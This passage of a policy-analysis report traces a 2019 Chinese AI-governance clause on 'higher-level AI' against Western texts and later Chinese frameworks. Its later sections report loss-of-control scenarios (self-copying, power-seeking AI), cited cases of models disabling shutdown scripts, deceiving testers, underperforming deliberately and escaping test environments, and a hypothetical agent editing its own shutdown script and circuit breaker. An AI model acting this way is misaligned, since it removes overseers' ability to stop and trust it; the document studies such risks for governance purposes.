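| How severe the harm is | Catastrophic or existential | "Potential risks" | "Potential risks" |
| What the aim is | Benefit for all humanity, not one state or organisation | AI always beneficial to society and nature | AI always developing in a direction good for humankind |

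Most of the differences between the Asilomar principles and the June 2019 wording were already present in the Beijing AI Principles in May, before a committee under a ministry issued the June text. The Beijing AI Principles name the technologies that worried the Asilomar signatories, but leave out the reasons for the worry and the measures to deal with it. They don't mention catastrophe, and they have no proportionality rule and no special controls on AI that improves itself.

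The committee made smaller changes, and not all of them weakened the sentence. It replaced the three named kinds of AI with one general term and left out the strategic designs. But it asked people to carry out research, which the Beijing drafters had only wanted to encourage, and it added a request to anticipate risks. It dropped nature from the aim, although it asked for green development in its third principle.

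The English versions make the two texts look more alike than they are. Both contain the words "to ensure that AI will always be beneficial", a phrase long enough that it is unlikely to match by chance. But the version that China Daily published under the name of the National Governance Committee for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence is a loose translation, and the translator may have consulted the English version of the Beijing principles. The shared wording is therefore better evidence that the translator drew on the Beijing principles than that the committee did.

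Comparing the English Beijing text with the Chinese original of the clause avoids this problem. In the version signed by the 国家新一代人工智能治理专业委员会, the words for continuing research, potential risks, ensuring and "always" (始终) all have counterparts in the Beijing text. Both texts also put research into the risks first and lasting benefit second. This comparison shows that the ideas match, but it can't show that the committee copied Chinese phrases. Most of these words are also common in official Chinese, so a match on any one of them is weak evidence of borrowing.

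### The case for descent

The surrounding text is better evidence than the sentence alone. The governance committee's last two principles cover the same ground as the last four in the Beijing document, and in the same order:

- The Beijing drafters asked for cooperation across disciplines, domains and regions. The committee did the same in its seventh principle.
- They wanted rules to adapt as AI develops, without hindering its proper use. The committee opened its eighth principle by asking people to respect how AI develops and to deal with risks while promoting innovation.
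- They wanted people to put the principles into practice through the whole life cycle of AI. So did the committee, in its next sentence.
- They ended with research on the potential risks of more advanced AI. The committee ended with the higher-level AI clause.

Among the smaller matches, both groups warned against monopolies over data and platforms, and both wanted people to be able to withdraw data they had agreed to share. They might well have arrived at several of these points separately, since the points were common in AI ethics at the time, but the same sequence of four is much less likely to be a coincidence.

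Three of the committee's seven members also had a personal or institutional connection to the Beijing principles. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence credits Zeng as lead drafter, and Xue Lan and Huang Tiejun worked at universities that endorsed the principles on the day they were released. The academy was also close enough to the ministry for vice-minister Li Meng to speak at its conference that October, as Huanqiu reported.

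The overlap makes it very likely that the two drafts are connected, but it doesn't show which came first. The science minister said in May that the committee was already drafting. The committee may have had a version of the clause by the time the Beijing principles came out, and Zeng could have carried the idea from the committee to the academy. He could also have written both sentences from his own recommendation of December 2018, in which case neither text comes from the other. The 23-day interval is long enough for borrowing, but it is also what one would expect if the same person was working on both documents at once.

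Some of the similarity may just come from standard official phrasing. In his 2018 lecture, Tan said people should respect a discipline's "natural laws of development", and New America's translation of the eighth principle opens with nearly the same advice about AI. This overlap doesn't show that Tan wrote the principle.

No early draft of the clause, minutes of the committee's meetings or drafter's account seems to be public, though any of these could settle how the sentence came about. The closest thing to a drafter's account is Zeng's June 2019 discussion of the Governance Principles with the presenter Liu Xin on The Point, a CGTN television programme. Zeng's institute announced his appearance but did not report what he said about them.

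On this evidence, the two Chinese sentences almost certainly have a common origin, and Zeng is by far the most likely person to have brought the idea to the committee. The committee, or Zeng on its behalf, more likely than not worked from the Beijing wording, which was finished and published first. This last inference is the least certain because it is based on the order of publication, not on any record of the drafting.

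The link back to Asilomar is much looser. It shows most clearly in the Beijing document's principle on cooperation, which aims to avoid a "malicious AI race". The Asilomar signatories had asked developers to cooperate so that nobody cut corners on safety, and Zeng's 2018 paper mentions their concern about races. The governance committee left races out of the June text but included the general idea that people should prepare for AI more advanced than existing systems. Asilomar had helped to spread that idea, though it was not unique to Asilomar.

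### Why AGI and superintelligence disappeared

If the committee started from the Beijing wording, it deliberately removed the terms AGI and superintelligence. It may have done so because the members couldn't agree on them and "higher-level AI" was vague enough for both Li Renhan and Zeng to accept.

However, many organisations had recently accepted the explicit terms. The Chinese title of the Beijing document, 人工智能北京共识, means "Beijing consensus on AI". Baidu belonged to the industry league that helped to launch it, two months after Li Yanhong had dismissed the idea that AI would surpass humans. This suggests that a company risked little by endorsing a sentence about superintelligence, or that nobody at Baidu read the whole document. It also makes the terms look less divisive than one might expect, although a university or an industry league can endorse a document that many of its members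 would not have signed.

The committee may also have been reluctant to put speculative ideas in an official text. It was writing under a ministry, and Tan had told the national legislature only months earlier that fears of robot rule were a misconception. A sentence about superintelligence could have seemed to endorse those fears. This explains the removal of "superintelligence" quite well, but it is less convincing for AGI, since Tan had said the field was moving toward general AI.

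Neither explanation accounts for the removal of "augmented intelligence", which was neither speculative nor frightening. Zeng and colleagues noted in their comparison that IBM had promoted AI as a way to augment human intelligence while denying that its systems would realistically become conscious or act independently. Drafters who only wanted to avoid science fiction could have kept "augmented intelligence" and cut the other two terms. The removal of all three suggests that the drafters were partly just shortening the text. Their document had eight principles, compared with 15 in the Beijing one, and one broad phrase took up less room than a list of technical terms that would have needed explaining.

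The committee may also have wanted to leave room to define the term later. That would fit with agile governance, but it is the weakest explanation. The committee did not promise a definition or say who should write one, and almost any vague term can be defined later, whether or not anyone planned it.

Official caution and the need for brevity together seem the most likely explanation, but disagreement among the members would have produced much the same wording. A draft from before the consultation could help distinguish these explanations. If it contained "superintelligence", someone objected to the term or cut it during the consultation or final editing. If it already said "higher-level AI", the drafters had chosen the milder term before they asked for outside opinions.

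## How Western governments wrote about advanced AI in the same years

Before June 2019, White House officials, members of the European Parliament, the California legislature and an expert group in Brussels had all raised the subject of far more capable AI, and each had described the danger more openly than the Chinese governance committee later did in its clause on higher-level AI. The clause stands out because the committee asked for research into the risks without calling them remote, speculative or disputed. Those writing in Washington and Brussels took care to add such qualifications.

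### How openly they described the danger

White House officials gave the subject about a page in *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), a report from the National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across US federal agencies. They used "general AI" to mean much the same as AGI, and described the fear that such a system would set off a cycle of self-improvement and leave people far behind. In the worst case, they wrote, humans would be "no longer in control of their destiny at best and extinct at worst". They added that science fiction had long dealt with this subject, and that machine intelligence might plausibly keep rising gradually even after it passed the human level.

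Some members of the European Parliament were blunter. A European Parliament (2017) report on robotics includes a recital, one of the numbered reasons that come before its requests, about AI surpassing human intellect "within the space of a few decades". If people did not prepare, the members wrote, humanity might lose the capacity to control its own creation and perhaps to ensure "the survival of the species". This wording comes from a version of the report, not from the resolution that Parliament adopted on 16 February 2017, the European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), and members can amend a recital before the final vote. The passage is therefore good evidence that European legislators were discussing loss of control by then, but it does not establish the position of the whole Parliament.

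The California Legislature endorsed an existing set of principles in its resolution *23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2018), which reached the state's Secretary of State on 7 September 2018. The resolution supported all 23 principles as "guiding values" for the development of AI and for related public policy. The state Senate backed it unanimously, according to the Future of Life Institute's *State of California Endorses Asilomar AI Principles* (2018). The principles include ones on existential risk, superintelligence and strict controls for self-improving AI. On paper, California had accepted much stronger demands than China's governance committee would make nine months later.

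The legislators may not have had those particular principles in mind. A California State Assembly committee that later analysed an almost identical measure gave research ethics, transparency and accountability as examples of what the principles covered. A legislator could support the principles as a whole because of those topics, without thinking about superintelligence.

The European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence went into more detail in its *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, published on 18 December 2018. Its examples of possible long-term concerns were AI with subjective experience, AI that makes its own moral judgements and acts on them, and AGI that improves itself without supervision.

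They also explained how people might lose control of self-improving AI. Nothing would guarantee that the designers' goals would survive each round of improvement, so the system might stop acting on human values even if the designers had built them in carefully. The group stressed that no existing system worked like this and that the possibility seemed very distant.

### What they thought should follow

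After describing possible human extinction, the White House officials concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligence "should have little impact on current policy". They argued that the government should do almost exactly the same things whether or not the fears were justified. It should deal with the security, privacy and safety problems that AI was already causing, and fund research on longer-term capabilities and how to manage them.

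The argument works for measures that are useful whether or not the fears are justified, but not for those that are worthwhile only if they are. Engineers who get a driverless car to behave safely on an unfamiliar road learn something that would help with more capable machines. But a rule that developers must prove they can shut a system down before they make it more capable might be essential if the fears are justified and an unnecessary burden if they are not. The officials also limited the argument to the near and medium term, so someone would have to recognize when that period had ended.

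They did provide for that. The National Science and Technology Council had a subcommittee on AI, and the officials recommended that it monitor the field and report regularly to senior members of the administration, especially about milestones. They also wanted the government to watch for milestones in other countries, and companies to tell it when one was likely to be reached soon. At public workshops, they had asked researchers how the government could tell that general AI was approaching. The researchers tended to suggest three kinds of sign:

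- one system that copes with a broad range of loosely defined tasks, such as a robot that does all the routine cleaning in a house as well as a person
- a single method that solves problems which used to need several different ones
- a solution to a specific technical problem, such as getting a system trained to translate English into Spanish to use what it has learned on Chinese and French

Monitoring for milestones is much more specific than "research and foresight", because it gave the people doing the monitoring something to look for. But under the proposal, reaching a milestone would only have led to a report and would not have obliged anyone to change course.

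The officials were less convincing on timing. They agreed with what they called the consensus of private-sector experts, that general AI was at least decades away, and the covering letter called it very unlikely within 20 years. Yet they also cited a survey in which half of the AI researchers who responded thought there was at least an even chance of it by 2040, only 24 years away. They also cited a review which found that technology forecasts more than ten years ahead were rarely better than coin flips. If that is right, their own forecast deserved little trust. This does not affect the argument that the same policies suit both cases, which does not depend on a date. But a forecast of "decades" makes it easier to treat the near and medium term as comfortably long.

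The EU expert group thought the probability of its long-term scenarios might be very low but that the harm could in some cases be very high. It concluded that people should keep the scenarios in mind and spend resources on reducing the uncertainty. This is close to the Asilomar rule of matching effort to expected impact, and both are hard to apply when probabilities are unknown. The group also wanted to cover "black swans", which it defined as events so rare that nobody can compute their probability scientifically, so it is hard to know how much research would be enough.

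In practice, the EU group and the committee made very similar requests. Both asked for research on the risks of future AI, and neither asked for limits on building it. The White House officials had also asked for this research, more than two and a half years before the committee did, but in a passage whose main message was that such concerns should not drive policy.

A recital gives a reason for the requests that follow it. The one in the European Parliament's report described a danger but contained no request of its own beyond the implied advice to prepare. In its clause, the Chinese committee asked for research but gave no reason for it.

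The UK government's *National AI Strategy*, published in September 2021, was the clearest government text of the period, but it came two years after the Chinese one. It conceded that AGI "may seem like a science fiction concept" and that breakthroughs had been promised in about 20 years' time since the 1950s. It still took the "firm stance" that it was critical to watch how the technology developed, to take AGI and "more general AI" seriously, and to steer AI in a peaceful direction that suited human values. Its first priority, like that of the American officials in 2016, was existing AI.

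Later in the strategy, the government said that it took seriously the long-term risk of non-aligned AGI, meaning AGI whose goals do not match human ones. It gave the Office for AI, a government unit, the job of coordinating work across departments to assess long-term safety and risks, which would include assessing the government's technical expertise. The UK had therefore assigned work on AGI to a named office by 2021, two years before it hosted the summit that produced the Bletchley Declaration. "More general AI" is a comparative phrase like the committee's "more advanced AI", and almost as vague, but the British ministers put AGI next to it, which made their meaning clear.

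### The texts side by side

The table applies the five elements to each passage on advanced AI. For the European Parliament, it uses the recital from the report, not the adopted resolution.

| Text | Which AI | What must be done | Who must act | How severe the harm is | What the aim is |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Science and Technology Council, October 2016 | General AI and superintelligence | Fund research on longer-term capabilities; monitor milestones | The federal government; a named subcommittee does the monitoring | Loss of control or extinction, in a scenario the officials called dystopian | Capacity to deal with speculative long-term risks |
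| European Parliament, recital in a report | AI that surpasses human intellect | Prepare, by implication | Nobody named | Loss of control, perhaps a threat to human survival | Humanity stays in charge of its creation and its destiny |
| California Legislature, September 2018 | All that Asilomar covers, including superintelligence | Treat the principles as guiding values | Nobody named | Catastrophic or existential, through Asilomar | Benefit for all humanity, through Asilomar |
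| EU expert group, draft of December 2018 | Self-improving AGI, conscious AI, AI that acts on its own moral judgements | Keep the risks in view; spend resources on reducing uncertainty | Nobody named; the guidelines address everyone who develops or uses AI | Possibly very high, with a very low probability | Less uncertainty about long-term risks |
| Higher-level AI clause, June 2019 | "Higher-level AI", undefined | Carry out continuing research and anticipation | Nobody named; all parties in AI development, through the preamble | "Potential risks" | AI always develops in a direction good for humankind |
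| UK government, September 2021 | AGI and "more general AI" | Watch, assess and steer the technology | The government; the Office for AI coordinates the assessment | "Extreme risks" | Peaceful AI in line with human values |

The committee was vaguer than any of the other authors about which AI it meant and how much harm that AI could do. It was about as specific as the EU group about what action was required, and less specific than the American and British officials.

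Only the two executive bodies named an office to do the work. This difference probably reflects authority more than concern. A government can give its own office a task, whereas expert advisers and legislators passing a resolution usually have to ask somebody else. Limited authority only partly excuses the committee, which could still have recommended somebody.

### Authors with different jobs

None of these documents does quite the same job as the *Governance Principles*, which makes it risky to rank the countries by them.

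The two legislatures were expressing opinions. The European Parliament adopted its resolution by a large majority, but the text made recommendations to the European Commission, the EU's executive arm. Members asked the Commission to propose a directive on civil law rules for robots, according to Parliament's official summary, *Civil law rules on robotics*. The Californian resolution expressed support for a set of values. Legislators often vote for such texts because they agree with the general direction, and they may not be willing to defend every sentence. It is also easier for them to use dramatic language about human survival when they do not have to run a programme to protect it.

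The American report of 2016 can more reasonably be treated as a government's view, because an interagency committee reviewed it and agreed with its contents. But the officials published it in October 2016, three months before their administration left office. By June 2019 another president had been in office for more than two years, so the report is better evidence that the US government had considered the subject than that it still held the same view.

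The Trump administration issued an executive order on AI in February 2019. An executive order is a president's instruction to federal agencies, and a president has little reason to use one to speculate about technology that may be decades away. If such an order left out advanced AI, that would show only that the president had no instruction to give about it.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, adopted AI principles in May 2019, and the G20 group of large economies adopted its own in June. China is not a member of the OECD, but it belongs to the G20 and endorsed the G20 AI Principles days before the governance committee published its eight principles. The Chinese government was therefore willing to agree to a common text on AI with the United States, Japan and the large European states.

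The G20 text and China's principles came out of processes too different for us to treat the first as these governments' common position and the higher-level AI clause as China's own addition. All the G20 members had to accept a single wording, so the text reflects what the most reluctant of them would agree to. Even if every G20 government had privately worried about AGI, a few objections could have kept the subject out. The governance committee had to satisfy seven members, the people it consulted and a ministry. China's endorsement of the G20 text is also little evidence about the committee's clause, since the diplomats and officials who agree on an international text are not usually the experts who draft principles at home.

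The absence of risks from higher-level AI in the executive order, the OECD principles and the G20 principles therefore doesn't show that China was ahead of the West. Showing that would require a Western text that left out these risks even though its drafters were free to raise them and had a reason to do so.

### The closest counterpart

The EU expert group is the closest counterpart to China's governance committee. Both consisted of appointed experts who wrote ethical guidance for an executive body, and neither group's guidance was legally binding. Both addressed everyone who works with AI, and they wrote within six months of each other.

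The Europeans brought up AGI first and explained the risk far better. The EU expert group began its passage on longer-term concerns by saying that the subject had been "highly controversial" among its members and that they had not agreed how far the scenarios were a cause for concern. It asked the public for views on this point. More than 500 comments on the whole draft arrived by 1 February 2019, according to the European Commission's web page *Draft Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2018), and the group published its final guidelines in April. The December passage therefore records a debate that was still under way and does not show what the 52 members finally decided.

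The published draft was itself milder than an earlier one in at least one respect. *EU presents draft AI ethical guidelines*, a note by the law firm Freshfields, says that a leaked version had "red lines", a list of uses of AI that should not happen in the EU. In the published version, the group discussed "critical concerns" instead. That change was about applications of AI in general, so it isn't evidence that anyone toned down the passage on AGI. But the group did replace firm language with something more members could accept, and the governance committee may have done the same when it settled on "higher-level AI".

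The European experts named self-improving AGI and had to admit that they could not agree on it. If the Chinese experts also disagreed, they did not say so. Seven people can agree on a wording more easily than 52, especially if it is loose. The Chinese clause may therefore express no doubt because it is vague and follows the habits of official drafting, more than because its drafters were more confident that the risk was real.

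The governance committee also gave the subject a more prominent place than the Europeans did, making it part of one of its eight principles. The Europeans put it in a list of critical concerns, outside their ethical principles and their ten requirements for trustworthy AI, none of which is specifically about future systems. In the short summary of guidance at the end of that chapter, they reduced the whole list to the advice to "remain vigilant for areas of critical concern". A hurried reader could easily miss the European draft's passage on AGI, but would be less likely to miss the clause in the Chinese principles, which are only eight short paragraphs long.

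The EU group's draft carried a notice that it did not state an official position of the Commission. In China, a vice-minister listed the *Governance Principles* among his ministry's achievements four months after they came out. The Chinese clause therefore had more official backing than the European passage, though neither was binding.

### Whether China was ahead

Whether China appears to have been ahead depends on the comparison. Its clause had stronger official backing and more prominence than the EU draft. But in the 2016 American report, officials had asked for research on longer-term AI 32 months before the clause and had named a body to watch for signs that such AI was approaching. California's endorsement also came before the clause and covered far stronger language, but it came from a single state and committed that state to very little.

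These comparisons support only the claim that the Chinese committee was early in putting an unqualified request for research on future AI into the main principles of a document that a national ministry was willing to call its own. The White House officials had requested similar research but told policymakers not to base policy on the worry, and the EU group had left the question open. The committee wasn't early in raising the subject, and it said less than either group about what might go wrong.

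Even the limited claim covers only the United States and Europe. In the report that warned about human survival, members of the European Parliament noted that the United States, China, Japan and South Korea were considering rules for robotics and AI and had already taken some steps. If experts working for the Japanese or South Korean government had made the same kind of request earlier, the Chinese clause would look less distinctive.

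## What became of the clause in Chinese domestic documents

The governance committee left higher-level AI out of its Ethical Norms of September 2021. Three years later another body, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, described a future AI that copies itself and competes with people for control, a scenario that goes much further than anything in the 2019 principles. Chinese domestic policy clearly still addressed the subject, but it is much less clear that the clause had any influence on this.

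Later drafters could have cited the 2019 principles, repeated the clause's wording, or restated its idea. A citation is the best evidence of influence. Shared wording is weaker evidence because Chinese officials use many of the same stock phrases. A shared idea is the weakest evidence because by the 2020s many people worried about advanced AI independently of the committee.

### The Ethical Norms of 2021

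The *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence* have 25 articles, addressed to people who manage, develop, supply or use AI. Among the documents covered here, only the norms clearly cite the Governance Principles. In the preamble, the committee said it was issuing the norms partly to implement the principles in detail. Like the principles, the norms have no enforcement mechanism. Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) translated them in full, and its *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released* (2021) points out in the introduction that the committee specified neither enforcement nor punishments.

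The sentence on higher-level AI does not appear in article 5, on agile governance, where it would most obviously belong. In the Chinese text, signed 国家新一代人工智能治理专业委员会, the article opens with the same words as the eighth principle, about respecting the regularities of AI development. The committee then asked managers to recognise AI's potential and limits, keep improving governance, and avoid losing touch with reality or chasing quick results.

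Part of the clause reappears three articles later, in article 8 on risk prevention, where the committee called for more study and judgement of potential risks (潜在风险研判) as AI develops. "Potential risks" is the phrase used in 2019, and 研判 is a common compound that means much the same as the earlier "research and advance judgement" (研究和预判). But article 8 omits the reference to future, more advanced AI and the explicit "advance".

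The committee also made the request more practical. It added systematic monitoring and assessment, an early-warning mechanism, and a better capacity to deal with ethical risks. It put the article in the chapter on management, which it defined as planning, policymaking, standard-setting, the allocation of resources, and supervision. The 2019 principles had not made anyone in particular responsible for studying higher-level AI. Under the Ethical Norms, the people who run AI policy should study the potential risks of AI, but an official could comply fully with article 8 while working only on privacy complaints.

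In the second half of the 2019 clause, the committee wanted to ensure that AI always develops in a direction good for humankind. In article 3 of the Ethical Norms, it wanted to ensure that AI is always under human control (确保人工智能始终处于人类控制之下). Both phrases begin with the same eight characters, which mean "ensure that AI always".

Benefit and control are separate aims. A government could keep an AI system under perfect control and use it to do harm, and people could in principle lose control of a system that went on treating them well. The rest of the passage in article 3 says that people may refuse a service that uses AI, leave an interaction with it, or halt a system at any time. These rights seem meant for everyday services, such as a bank's automated customer service. Still, "always under human control" is broad enough to cover a complete loss of control. The committee was also firmer on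 this point in 2021 than in 2019, because it placed a requirement on AI systems instead of only asking people to study them.

Under article 17, AI suppliers should prepare emergency mechanisms and compensation plans, monitor their systems, guard against systemic failures, and be ready to help others intervene. These measures would help if, for example, a fleet of delivery robots stopped in the road. The committee wrote the article for products already on the market, and it does not address more capable successors.

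Another line in article 3 may help explain why the clause on higher-level AI disappeared. The committee told people to view ethical questions objectively and neither understate nor exaggerate ethical risks. A member who thought talk of superintelligence was exaggerated could have used that line against the clause. But the line could equally be used against anyone who says AI will never surpass humans, so it is weak evidence of why the clause disappeared.

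Xue Lan, the committee's chair, gave a reason for issuing the norms in an interview on the website of Schwarzman College, which he heads. He said that if people ignore the small problems a new technology brings, these can build up into large ones, until the whole of society opposes the technology and its development stalls. The danger he describes is public opposition to AI, not AI acting against people. This concern fits a document that is mostly about privacy, bias and informed consent.

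The Ethical Norms implement the 2019 principles rather than replace them, so the sentence on higher-level AI still stood, though it was not binding. Its omission from the Norms does not mean that the committee had changed its mind. The most likely explanation is that the committee was writing rules of conduct for people at work, and a developer or a hospital manager has little use for an instruction to study AI that does not exist yet.

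### Ethics rules for all of science

In March 2022 the general offices of the Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council issued opinions, a kind of policy directive, on the ethics of science and technology. These offices have far more authority than an expert committee. They made agile governance one of their general requirements, under which they asked for early warning of ethical risks and for 跟踪研判, which means tracking a risk and judging it as it develops. Early warning involves a little anticipation, but a risk has to exist already before anyone can track it.

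The opinions also show why shared wording is weak evidence. Their drafters asked for more "bottom-line thinking and awareness of risk" (底线思维和风险意识), a phrase the committee had used six months earlier in article 8. Bottom-line thinking is a party expression for preparing for the worst case. It is much more likely that both groups of drafters took the phrase from ordinary official language than that the party leadership took it from an AI committee.

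According to the summary in CSET's *Opinions on Strengthening the Governance of Science and Technology Ethics* (2022), the drafters thought AI was one of the fields that particularly deserved ethical scrutiny. AGORA's *Opinions on Strengthening the Governance of Science and Technology Ethics* (2022) records that institutions working on AI must set up ethics review committees and that the government committed to writing ethical norms for the field.

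In September 2023, the Ministry of Science and Technology and nine other bodies issued trial measures with detailed rules for these reviews. Article 1 bases the measures on the Science and Technology Progress Law, the 2022 opinions, and other unnamed rules. It does not name the Governance Principles, although the same ministry had overseen them.

Article 2 requires a review for research on people, including research that uses their personal data, and for research on animals. It also covers other work that might raise ethical problems for health, the environment, public order or sustainable development, and anything else for which the law requires a review. A project to build a much more capable AI system could easily qualify, for instance because it might disturb public order. Somebody would then have to examine that particular project, which the clause did not require. But a committee reviewing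 a proposal would not normally consider what might go wrong with systems that nobody has proposed.

### The AI Safety Governance Framework

The most explicit Chinese warnings about advanced AI come from a different part of the state, National Technical Committee 260 (TC260), which writes China's cybersecurity standards under the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. TC260 released its AI Safety Governance Framework on 9 September 2024 and presented it as a way to implement the Global AI Governance Initiative, China's October 2023 international statement, according to SESEC's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024). SESEC is a European project that follows standards work in China.

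TC260 said in this first version that it could not rule out a future in which AI obtains outside resources on its own, copies itself, becomes self-aware and seeks power. Such an AI might then compete with humans for control. *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, describes this as China's first explicit loss-of-control scenario in an AI safety framework.

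TC260 has published a new version every September since. Version 2.0, released on 15 September 2025, has finer risk classes and principles for grading them, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. In this version, the scenario begins with a sudden and unexpectedly large "leap" in the AI's intelligence, and the AI then gathers resources and copies itself. TC260 also added a principle called "trusted application, preventing loss of control".

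The framework sorts risks by source. The legal scholar Wen Yuheng told CCTV News' *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) that TC260 concentrated on two classes in the first version. Inherent risks come from flaws in the technology itself, such as a model's tendency to make things up, and application risks come from how people use it. In version 2.0, TC260 paid more attention to a third class, derivative risks, which are the wider effects on jobs, ethics and society.

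TC260 explained the reasoning behind the three classes in version 3.0. AI is a technology, so it has defects. It is a tool, so people can misuse it. It is also a science that imitates and extends human intelligence, so it can affect society as a whole and might escape human control. Loss of control therefore belongs to the third class, alongside damage to culture and the environment.

The measures attached to these risks are the biggest difference from 2019. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes those in version 2.0. TC260 wanted people to make the final decision at critical stages of an AI system. For extreme situations, it suggested "circuit breakers and one-click control" to cut a system off quickly. It also wanted developers to leave sensitive material out of the training data to keep models from helping terrorists make nuclear, biological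 or chemical weapons.

### What a named risk adds to a call for research

Suppose a company tells an AI agent to shut down, but the agent edits the shutdown script and keeps working. The company would still satisfy the higher-level AI clause if it had once commissioned a paper on the future of AI. Under version 2.0, a regulator could ask whether the company had a circuit breaker and have someone trip it to see whether the agent stopped.

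The regulator would have to choose to do this, because the framework isn't law. But Wen called it a ruler that regulators can use to measure companies, and he expected companies that follow it voluntarily to gain their customers' trust.

The example also shows a weakness in the remedy, because a circuit breaker made of a few lines of code is no safer than the shutdown script. The agent might edit either one. The breaker would have to be somewhere the agent cannot reach, such as the power supply. Even then, it would stop only the copy running on those machines, and one of TC260's fears was that a future AI might copy itself. One-click control would therefore be much less useful at the end of TC260's scenario than early on.

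Not every named risk comes with a real remedy. For flaws that spread from open-source models to products built on them, TC260 proposed only that assessment "should be strengthened". Sheehan and Singer found this unsatisfying, and it is hardly more specific than the clause. Unlike a list, an open-ended call for research also covers dangers nobody has thought of yet.

Version 2.0 also partly made up for the lack of a definition of "higher-level" AI in 2019. TC260 proposed to grade risks by how intelligent the system is, what people use it for, and how widely they use it. If two systems do the same job for the same number of people, the more intelligent one can get a higher grade. Sheehan and Singer thought the scheme was still rather general and bureaucratic. TC260 left each sector's regulators to adapt the scheme, and ten days after the release it invited organisations to help turn it into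 a formal standard.

None of this shows that loss of control had become a top priority. Sheehan and Singer count nearly 30 risks in version 2.0, and they note that China had written its binding AI rules so far mainly to control politically sensitive content. The first standards to take effect after version 1.0 included rules on labelling AI-generated content, which have little to do with loss of control. However, Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, considered the treatment of extreme risks one of the most important changes in version 2.0 and wrote that it brought existential risks into policy.

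Sheehan and Singer concluded that TC260's framework is mainly for domestic use. The domestic standards that version 1.0 led to are good evidence for this. TC260 also released version 2.0 during a domestic cybersecurity week, not at the United Nations meetings a week later. But it published both versions in English as well as Chinese, which suggests that it had foreign readers in mind too.

### Version 3.0 and the 2019 wording

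TC260 released version 3.0 on 14 September 2026, and it no longer treats loss of control as only a future concern. *人工智能安全治理框架3.0* (2026) lists among the inherent risks a model that takes permissions and outside resources without authorisation, deceives its testers, hides its real abilities or refuses instructions. TC260 cited industry reports of models that had disabled shutdown scripts, deliberately done badly in tests, and broken out of a test environment into real systems.

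Some phrases in version 3.0 come close to the clause. The table sets them beside the two texts from the governance committee.

| Part of the clause | Clause, 2019 | Ethical Norms, 2021 | Framework 3.0, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which AI | 未来更高级人工智能 (future, more advanced AI) | AI in general | AI that already shows signs of improving itself |
| Risks | 潜在风险 (potential risks) | 潜在风险 | 灾难性风险 (catastrophic risks) |
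| Task | 研究和预判 (research and advance judgement) | 研判 (study and judgement) | 研究 (research) on agreed norms for dealing with those risks |
| Aim | AI always develops in a direction good for humankind | AI always under human control | AI always under human control; AI benefits humankind |

The request for research on catastrophic risks is the closest thing the clause has to a successor. It appears in a long sentence that introduces the framework's principles and ends by saying that AI should benefit humankind, so the sentence combines research and benefit much as the clause did. TC260 was far more open about how bad things might get but, like the committee, did not say who should do the research or by when. TC260 wanted people to work out norms that everyone could accept, whereas the committee wanted them to study the risks.

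The term 预判 (advance judgement) also reappears in the preface, where TC260 wrote that AI was beginning to accelerate its own development and that people should watch for the possibility of it outpacing human 预判 and control. The 2019 principles had called for advance judgement as though it required only effort, but by 2026 TC260 doubted that people would always be able to provide it.

Agile governance is still one of the principles, but the risk of losing control has moved from it to a separate principle, the fifth. That principle ends with the same 16 characters about human control that the governance committee used in the Ethical Norms in 2021. The match is not accidental, but TC260 did not necessarily take the wording directly from the Ethical Norms, because a phrase can pass through many official texts in five years. The Global AI Governance Initiative would be the first place to look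 for an intermediate source.

Other parts of the Governance Principles lasted better than the clause. In 2021 the National Governance Committee for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence (国家新一代人工智能治理专业委员会) repeated the seventh principle's wording on cooperation across disciplines and borders almost unchanged, and TC260 used most of the same phrases in 2026. The 2019 document's subtitle, which reads "develop responsible artificial intelligence" in the version the committee signed, appeared on the cover of a January 2026 AI safety report from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute. Official drafters evidently reuse wording they like, but the words for "more advanced AI" appear in neither the Ethical Norms nor the preface and principles of version 3.0.

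TC260 did not say its framework derived from the Governance Principles either. The release notice, in Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), traces the series to the Global AI Governance Initiative and to the two earlier versions. In the preface, TC260 mentions only the earlier versions. Drafters under one agency may prefer not to credit a committee under another, so the lack of a citation does not prove that they were unaware of the 2019 text. But TC260 need not have borrowed from it, because cybersecurity specialists following the news in 2026 would have had good reason to write about models that escape their test environments.

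### AI agents, standards and a possible law

The newest domestic measures mostly concern AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps with little supervision. In May 2026 the Cyberspace Administration, the economic planning agency and the industry ministry issued a policy that lists "operational loss of control" among the risks of agents, according to Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’*, which draws on the same Reuters reporting. Under the policy, developers have to get better at detecting, blocking and reversing improper behaviour by agents. Users should know which decisions an agent makes on its own and keep the final say.

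An agent could go out of control in this way without being especially intelligent. One that misreads an instruction and deletes a company's customer records is out of control in the operational sense, even though a person can still switch it off. The policy therefore deals with a more ordinary danger than the one in TC260's scenario, although detecting and blocking bad behaviour would help with both.

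Standards for agents are also becoming more specific. In an appendix to version 3.0, TC260 set out how to manage an agent from start to finish. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, a Korean commentary, compares this to personnel management. Each agent gets an identity and only the permissions it needs, a human approves its riskiest actions, and when its work ends, someone cancels its credentials and stops any processes still running. China already has a standard on agent identity, GB/Z 185-2026.

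China is preparing a mandatory national standard on agent safety. Brian Tse, who runs the research group Concordia AI, told Reuters that it would be the first of its kind in the world. If it comes into force, it will oblige companies to act, which neither the clause nor the framework could do. The drafters' definition of an agent will then matter a great deal, because companies will want to know whether their products meet it.

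A general law on AI is further off. Sun Xiaobo, the foreign ministry's senior official for AI, told a United Nations meeting in August 2026 that China was speeding up research into broader AI legislation, The Straits Times reported. The State Council's 2017 plan had set 2025 as the target for initial laws. Such research comes some way before a bill, and Sun's reported remark does not indicate whether the law would cover AI that people cannot control.

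## What China has said internationally since 2022

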